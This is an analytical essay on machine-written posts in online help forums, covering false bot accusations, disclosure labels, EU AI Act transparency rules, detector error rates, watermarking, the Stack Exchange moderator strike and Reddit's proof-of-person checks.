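Nobody seems to have counted how often forum members wrongly accuse an asker of being a bot or of using one, but moderators report that it happens. A moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that the possibility of AI led members to accuse one another, which the moderators treated as incivility. Seven of the 15 moderators in the study relied on members to report suspicious posts, which invites more such accusations. Moderators of r/WritingPrompts, where people post short fiction, tested an automatic checker, found that it flagged every poem as AI, and never used it.

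Askers can get into trouble for mentioning a chatbot. Da Silva and colleagues studied people who took a question to Stack Overflow after trying ChatGPT, and found that moderators had removed more than 20 percent of the questions. They believe the reason was the site's ban on ChatGPT text, which covered questions as well as answers. Their evidence for this is thin, since Stack Overflow removed plenty of questions before ChatGPT was released. Health forums may have a gentler version of the same problem. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), a study of how an online patient community replies to people who mention AI, has a category for dismissive replies such as "Don't ask AI." That reply does little to help someone who came to the forum because an AI's answer frightened her.

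Arithmetic suggests that false accusations are common wherever machine-written questions are rare. Imagine 1,000 questions, 50 of them machine-written, and a moderator with a good eye who spots 80 percent of those and wrongly suspects 10 percent of the rest. (The numbers are invented, and generous to the moderator.) The moderator will suspect 40 machine-written questions and 95 human ones:

95 ÷ (95 + 40) = 70 percent

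Seven in ten of those the moderator suspects are people. If the moderator wrongly suspects 20 percent of people who write in a second language, they are twice as likely as native speakers to be suspected.

Second-language writers probably fare worse. Lloyd and colleagues cite research showing that detectors are biased against them, and that readers suspect members of some social groups more than others of using AI. Jakesch's experiments showed that people tend to take grammar mistakes as a sign of a machine, so a Polish asker who writes her own imperfect English may look like a bot to some readers. If she has a chatbot correct it, the smooth, symmetrical paragraphs make her look like a bot to other readers. Newcomers are also at a disadvantage, because moderators look at an account's history and newcomers have none.

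A wrongly accused asker also has no good way to clear herself. A member who answers questions can show what he knows when pressed, but a woman who says that her husband drinks can't prove it to strangers and shouldn't have to. The moderators of r/changemyview, for example, don't rely on a detector's result alone and try to talk to the member, but an ordinary reader who types "nice try, ChatGPT" under a plea for help makes no such effort.

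The fear of this can keep people away even if it seldom happens. With posting costing her 5, a human reply worth 10 and a chatbot's answer worth 4, the woman who feels sick every morning would post if she expected machines to write fewer than one in six replies. Suppose she also thinks there is one chance in ten that somebody will call her a fake, and that this would hurt her as much as a good reply would help. Her expected burden rises from 5 to 6, and the highest share of machine-written replies she will accept becomes:

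(10 − 6 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0

She would now stay away even if she were certain that people would write every reply. In this example, suspicion of bots deters her from asking more than the bots do.

### Askers and answerers whom AI helps

The same software lets some people take part who otherwise couldn't. Three of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed said AI could help members with poor English. One r/AskHistorians moderator considered it perfectly acceptable for an expert on German history to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it, because the contribution was the expert's own. Similarly, an asker who can describe her chest pain precisely in Polish but only vaguely in English will get better advice if a chatbot translates her question, and she may not post at all without it.

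Communities disagree about how much AI help to allow in posts. An r/changemyview moderator accepted posts that were mostly the member's own words, "just sort of juiced up by ChatGPT". The moderators of r/WritingPrompts, where the purpose is to practise writing, banned ChatGPT even though members had argued that this was like banning spelling checkers. Such a ban suits a writing club, but it would do real damage in a forum about tenancy law, where many of the people who most need help are recent immigrants who may use ChatGPT to write in English.

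AI can help people with wording, but that doesn't teach them a community's customs. *Navigating the Changing Landscape* cites interviews with Wikipedia editors in which experienced ones used AI to branch out into new subjects, while newcomers had their AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the guidelines. On Stack Overflow, too, askers began accepting a smaller share of answers from people who had previously mostly asked questions.

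The experts who stay have some reason to be pleased. Stack Overflow's members had spent years closing duplicate questions, and most of those questions now go to chatbots. By seven months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions made up 40.9 percent of posts, the highest share since at least 2020, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Many were about new combinations of specialist subjects. *Engagement or Entanglement* also reports that questions became better and more complex and drew more visits. Experts who enjoy hard problems now find more of them per hour, even though the site has fewer in total than before.

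Experts ask some of these questions themselves. In the year after ChatGPT's release, 3.34 percent of the questions from members who had mostly answered before carried a tag created that year, compared with 1.90 percent of those from habitual askers. For these members, the forum is becoming a place where specialists consult one another about topics too new to be in chatbots' training data. Beginners who would rather learn from a person than a chatbot will find it harder to get started there, because the easy questions that the newcomers Du studied once came back to ask, and later to answer, have mostly gone.

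## What labels, detectors and proof-of-person checks can restore

A woman who feels sick every morning will post on a forum if she has reason to believe that people will answer her. Sites have tried to reassure her by asking posters to label machine-written text, running software to detect it, and checking that a person is behind an account. These measures mostly burden honest posters, especially those who disclose using AI, write in a second language, or have good reason to hide who they are.

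### Who adds a label

Members who paste a chatbot's reply may disclose it voluntarily, or a site may require them to. Under enforced disclosure, moderators delete the post or suspend the account if they catch a member hiding the source. Stack Exchange has had a rule of this sort since February 2024.

A label lets the woman skip a machine-written reply and wait for another. It helps her more if she can conclude that unlabelled replies come from people, which depends on how many posters are honest. Suppose machines write 20 of every 100 replies. If posters label half of them, 10 of the 90 unlabelled replies are machine-written, or 11 percent. That is below the one in six she will accept, so she posts her question. If they label only two, 18 of the 98 unlabelled replies are machine-written, or 18 percent, and she asks a chatbot instead.

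Posters have a reason not to label machine-written answers. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments on disclosing AI use, and trust in the person who disclosed it fell in every one. Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* puts the number of participants at more than 5,000, though Dibia gives it as more than 3,000. People saw the work as a less legitimate, or less proper, way of doing the job. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still fell.

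Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, people must choose between risking a backlash now and risking a greater loss of trust if somebody exposes them later. Whether to keep quiet depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that a poster loses 2 units of trust by admitting AI use and 5 if someone else exposes it (both numbers are invented). He loses less trust on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 40 percent. The chance is usually far lower, since readers mostly do little better than guessing.

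Punishing posters who hide their use of machine text gives them more reason to disclose it. If exposure also means suspension and brings a poster's loss to 20, he is better off staying silent only when the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. But on a site that bans machine text altogether, a poster who admits using it loses the post too, so a ban discourages the honesty that would help askers.

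A pseudonymous forum member may have less trust to lose than the professionals Schilke and Reimann had in mind, but reputation is the only reward most volunteers get. *LLM or Human?* reviews an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when a label indicated that its creator had used AI, but thought the creator less qualified and less hard-working. If the engineer in Warsaw adds "translated with ChatGPT" to his explanation, some readers may conclude that he knows less about radiators.

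The wording of the label probably matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled AI-generated, regardless of whether the headlines were true or who had written them. The researchers explained that people took the label to mean no human had supervised the text. A note such as "I'm a heating engineer and a chatbot translated this from my Polish" avoids that misunderstanding.

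Short notes disclosing AI use may also do little to reduce trust in the poster. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports an experiment in which detailed notes about AI lowered readers' trust in news articles, while one-line notes didn't but still led readers to check the sources more often. A one-line note could help an asker by prompting her to check a reply, even if she can't be sure whether AI wrote the replies without one. The readers in the experiment knew they were reading a news outlet, though, and may judge a stranger's post more harshly.

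### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed disclosure duties. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, and providers of generative systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed several of the Act's deadlines, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, and nobody has to mark output from before August, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

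Article 50 also requires a visible label on AI text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's draft guidelines ruled out superficial checks and called for the responsible person's contact details to be easy to find, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*. The final guidelines make exceptions for routine corrections of spelling and grammar (CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*). A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

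Little of this applies to forum threads. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use of AI, so a member who pastes a chatbot's reply to collect points doesn't have to label it. A marketing firm does act professionally, but the duty to label covers only text on matters of public interest, and praise for a mattress hardly counts. A company that builds a bot to reply to strangers may have to disclose that the bot is AI, since the rules cover AI agents meant to interact with people. For most pasted replies, though, the only help the law gives an asker is the hidden mark, which she can't see.

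### How detectors work, and how often they are wrong

Some detectors measure how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Others learn from large collections of human and machine text and estimate the probability that a machine wrote a passage. Whoever runs the detector decides how high that probability must be to flag a post. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more machine text.

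Early detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, and withdrew it six months later. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays people wrote for an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61 percent as machine-written, because writers with a small vocabulary choose predictable words.

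The best detectors have improved a lot. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open one on many kinds of text. Pangram's almost never flagged human text or missed machine text, even in passages under 50 words and text that other software had disguised. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5 percent without missing much more machine text. Other detectors do worse. The one Sun and colleagues trained wrongly flagged between 1 and 2 percent of human posts, and the one Ibrahim and Zaki mainly relied on performed poorly on Reddit comments.

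A good detector wrongly accuses fewer people than a moderator judging by eye, but it can still accuse many. Suppose machines write 5 percent of the posts on a forum, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of human posts. Out of 1,000 posts, 50 are machine-written and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 19 of the 950 human posts:

19 ÷ (19 + 45) = 29.7 percent

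About 30 percent of the flagged posts are human, although the detector is wrong about only 2 percent of what people write. The result depends heavily on how common machine text is:

| Share of posts that are machine-written | Flagged posts that are human | Posts left unflagged that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% |

Only the last column matters to an asker. On a forum where machines write 20 percent of the replies, the detector would bring the share down to 2.5 percent, well under the one in six that the woman with the drug will accept, so it could bring her back. Where the share is already 1 percent, she has no reason to stay away, and removing flagged posts would delete about two posts by people for every one by a machine. Detectors are therefore most useful on a site like Quora, and do the most harm for the least benefit on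 a forum where people write nearly all the replies.

These figures assume a catch rate that the detector may not reach on reworded text. On the forum where 20 percent of posts are machine-written, if it caught only half of them, 11 percent of the unflagged posts would be machine-written, though she would still post. False alarms also affect some members more than others. If the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of posts by people writing in their second language, one of them who posts 20 times should expect two false accusations.

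The hidden marks that European law now requires could reduce false alarms, because the evidence comes from the company that made the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan for future Claude models, in which the marking software slightly influences the choice of words, adds no hidden characters and records nothing about the user. Other companies that signed the code of practice will use their own marks.

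In one widely studied watermarking design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours words from one half. Someone with the key can then count how often a text uses the favoured half. Human text does so about 50 percent of the time. If marked text does so 65 percent of the time, a 200-token passage (about 150 words) would contain about 130 favoured tokens, a count that fewer than one human passage in 50,000 would reach by chance. A 50-token passage would contain about 33, which one human passage in 60 would reach by chance.

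Forum replies are often too short for marking. According to Uuk, the people who drafted the code set 200 tokens as the length below which marking harms the quality of the text, so shorter replies may carry no usable mark. In the large subreddits that La Cava and colleagues studied, fewer than a quarter of comments reached 250 tokens. Posters can also reword a marked reply, or run a model on their own computer that adds no mark. The site also has to check for each company's mark and show readers the result.

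A mark can also count against an honest poster. If an engineer translates his own explanation with a chatbot that marks its output, his post will carry the same mark as a reply pasted by somebody who has never opened a radiator. A site that deleted every marked post would delete his explanation too.

### The strike over evidence

In 2023 Stack Exchange's moderators went on strike over how sure a moderator must be that an answer is machine-written before removing it. After Stack Overflow banned AI answers, moderators had deleted answers and suspended members, partly on the evidence of detectors. At the end of May the company told them to stop. Philippe Beaudette, its vice-president of community, said its analysis found that the detectors raised far too many false alarms. The strikers replied that the new policy let them remove AI answers only in very narrow circumstances, so machine text would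 spread even if members didn't want it.

Scholtz and colleagues describe the policy as a reversal of the ban and show how strongly members felt. The original ban had a net score of 5,249 votes, the highest ever on the network's policy forum. From June to August, 125 moderators who had signed a strike letter stopped closing questions and handling members' reports, and the reports piled up. The strike ended after the company and the moderators agreed on which signs could justify removing a post.

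The arithmetic above supports the company's complaint about detectors. The more harm a mistaken removal does, the more certain moderators need to be. If deleting an honest member's answer does nine times as much harm as deleting a machine-written one does good, moderators should delete only when they are at least 90 percent sure. When machines write 5 percent of posts, a detector's flag makes them only 70 percent sure, which is not enough. Wrongly suspending a member does more harm than wrongly deleting one answer, so suspension needs stronger evidence.

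Moderators can judge posts more accurately by combining a detector's result with other signs. A Server Fault moderator listed posting several long answers on unrelated subjects within a short time as a sign of chatbot use. Suppose that half of the members who paste machine text do this and only 2 percent of other members do, regardless of the detector's result. Of the 45 machine-written posts that the detector flagged, an average of 22.5 would also show this sign, compared with 0.38 of the 19 human ones. About 98 percent of the posts with both signs would be machine-written.

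With this caution, moderators would remove fewer than half of the 50 machine-written posts, so the share the asker sees would fall only from 5 percent to 2.8 percent. A member who pastes one machine-written reply a month would never show the second sign.

### Reddit's check on suspected accounts

Reddit looks for automated accounts but mostly leaves it to its communities to judge whether a person wrote a post. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts that behave like bots may have to prove that a person is behind them. He said Reddit wants to confirm that there is a person without learning who it is (Slashdot, *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026).

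Reddit's software decides whom to ask from signals such as how quickly an account writes and posts. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes the proofs it was considering:

- A passkey is a login key that a phone or computer releases when its owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. It shows that somebody was probably there, but one person can use passkeys for many accounts.
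- World ID, from a company called Tools for Humanity, gives people a credential after scanning their eyes. It is meant to show that each holder is a different person, without a name attached.
- Government identity documents are for places where the law demands them, including Britain and Australia. Reddit calls this the least private option.

Reddit may restrict accounts that fail a proof-of-person check. It also puts the label [App] on automated accounts that developers have registered. Social Media Today quotes Reddit CEO Steve Huffman as writing that anyone who sees the label is dealing with a machine. But people who use bots to deceive are unlikely to register them, so a missing label is weak evidence that an account belongs to a person. A moderator who uses a script for routine chores might also receive the label even though he types every comment himself.

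In July 2026 Reddit described a second measure, filters that use language models to look for suspicious behaviour from the moment somebody opens an account. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) gives the company's figures. Its automated systems block 23 million views of spam a day, catch about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancel nearly two million fake votes. Users saw 20 percent less spam in the first three months of 2026 than in the three months before. Nearly all of that period came before the March announcement, so the check on suspected accounts can't have caused the improvement. Reddit also removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, a long-standing figure according to PPC Land. These figures don't include the number of people the software mistook for bots.

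Proof-of-person checks can help an asker by reducing spam, but she learns nothing from them about the person who pasted a reply. Reddit's sitewide rules allow members to write posts with AI. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the Zurich researchers' accounts on r/changemyview would have passed the check because a researcher was behind each one. Novaknown is right about this, since a researcher who read every comment before it went up could also have unlocked a phone. But the article also claims that nobody caught the accounts, when Reddit hid 21 of the 34 within two weeks.

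Huffman leaves it to Reddit's members to judge AI-written posts. According to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO*, he complained that "the writing sucks" when people use AI, and said Reddit would help users and subreddits reject such posts. Voters can do so only if they notice the AI writing, and La Cava and colleagues found that they mostly didn't downvote such comments.

A stronger check could also restore the independence of replies, which askers need. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for about 9 cents and accounts registered in 2022 for about 56 cents. At those prices, five fake owners praising the same mattress would cost a marketer less than $3. If every account needed its own World ID, the marketer would have to recruit five people. They could still paste the same advertisement, but running a thousand accounts would be expensive. Reddit doesn't guarantee that each account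 belongs to a different person, because it checks only the accounts it suspects and accepts passkeys.

### What checks cost people who need to hide

Requiring everyone to prove they are human would burden the people with the most reason to ask a forum anonymously. For example, a woman whose husband drinks might keep him from finding her post by writing it in a notes app, then opening a new account late at night and pasting in 600 words at once. Software that watches new accounts and measures posting speed could mistake her for a bot. A passkey check takes seconds, but it may leave an entry for the new account on a phone or password manager she shares with him. If she refuses the check, she may lose the account while she is waiting for advice.

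Reddit says it would design the checks so that it never receives anyone's real identity, but a frightened person has to know and believe that before she agrees to one. Several users told Huffman they would leave if Reddit required identity documents. PPC Land mentions that one of them had lost her Instagram account after Instagram's software misidentified her as a bot, and couldn't get it back even after sending in video recordings of herself.

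Members could also use the check against one another. Reddit plans to treat comments that call somebody a bot as evidence when it decides which accounts look suspicious. A group that dislikes an asker's opinions could therefore accuse her repeatedly to try to get her account questioned, and PPC Land reports that Huffman's post described no safeguard against this. False accusations already discourage askers, and they could now also lead Reddit to demand proof that an asker is a person.

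Readers may lose some anonymity too. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports a plan, announced in October, to end browsing without an account, mainly to stop software from copying the site. Under the plan, someone would need an account to read a thread about leaving a violent partner. The requirement would give people who ask questions no new evidence about who replies.

### Machine answers in a place of their own

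A site can also offer machine answers openly and keep them apart from human replies. Reddit Answers and Stack Overflow's AI Assist both do this, drawing on members' old posts. Nobody has to prove they are human, and askers who want a quick summary can get one.

This changes the decision for the woman with the drug. When she had to choose between a forum and a chatbot, she stayed away if she expected machines to write more than one in six replies. If she can read a labelled machine answer first, she only has to ask what posting would add. Suppose that a person's account of the nausea adds 8 to what she already knows, a pasted reply adds nothing, and posting still costs her 5. She will post as long as *p*, the share of replies she expects to be machine-written, satisfies:

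8 × (1 − *p*) > 5

That holds whenever *p* is below 37.5 percent, so she can tolerate about twice as much machine text. Well-meaning members also have less reason to paste in a chatbot's reply when one is already on the page. But if the labelled answer satisfies most people, fewer will post, and the tool will have fewer new human answers to draw on.

In 2026 Stack Overflow launched a trial site called Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents post solutions and check one another's. Programmers who read it know that machines wrote the answers, and an agent that has tested a fix can report the result without posing as a person. Honest human posters on the main site don't have to do anything extra. But members can still copy an agent's solution into a human thread to earn points, so the main site still needs its ban on AI answers and moderators to enforce it.
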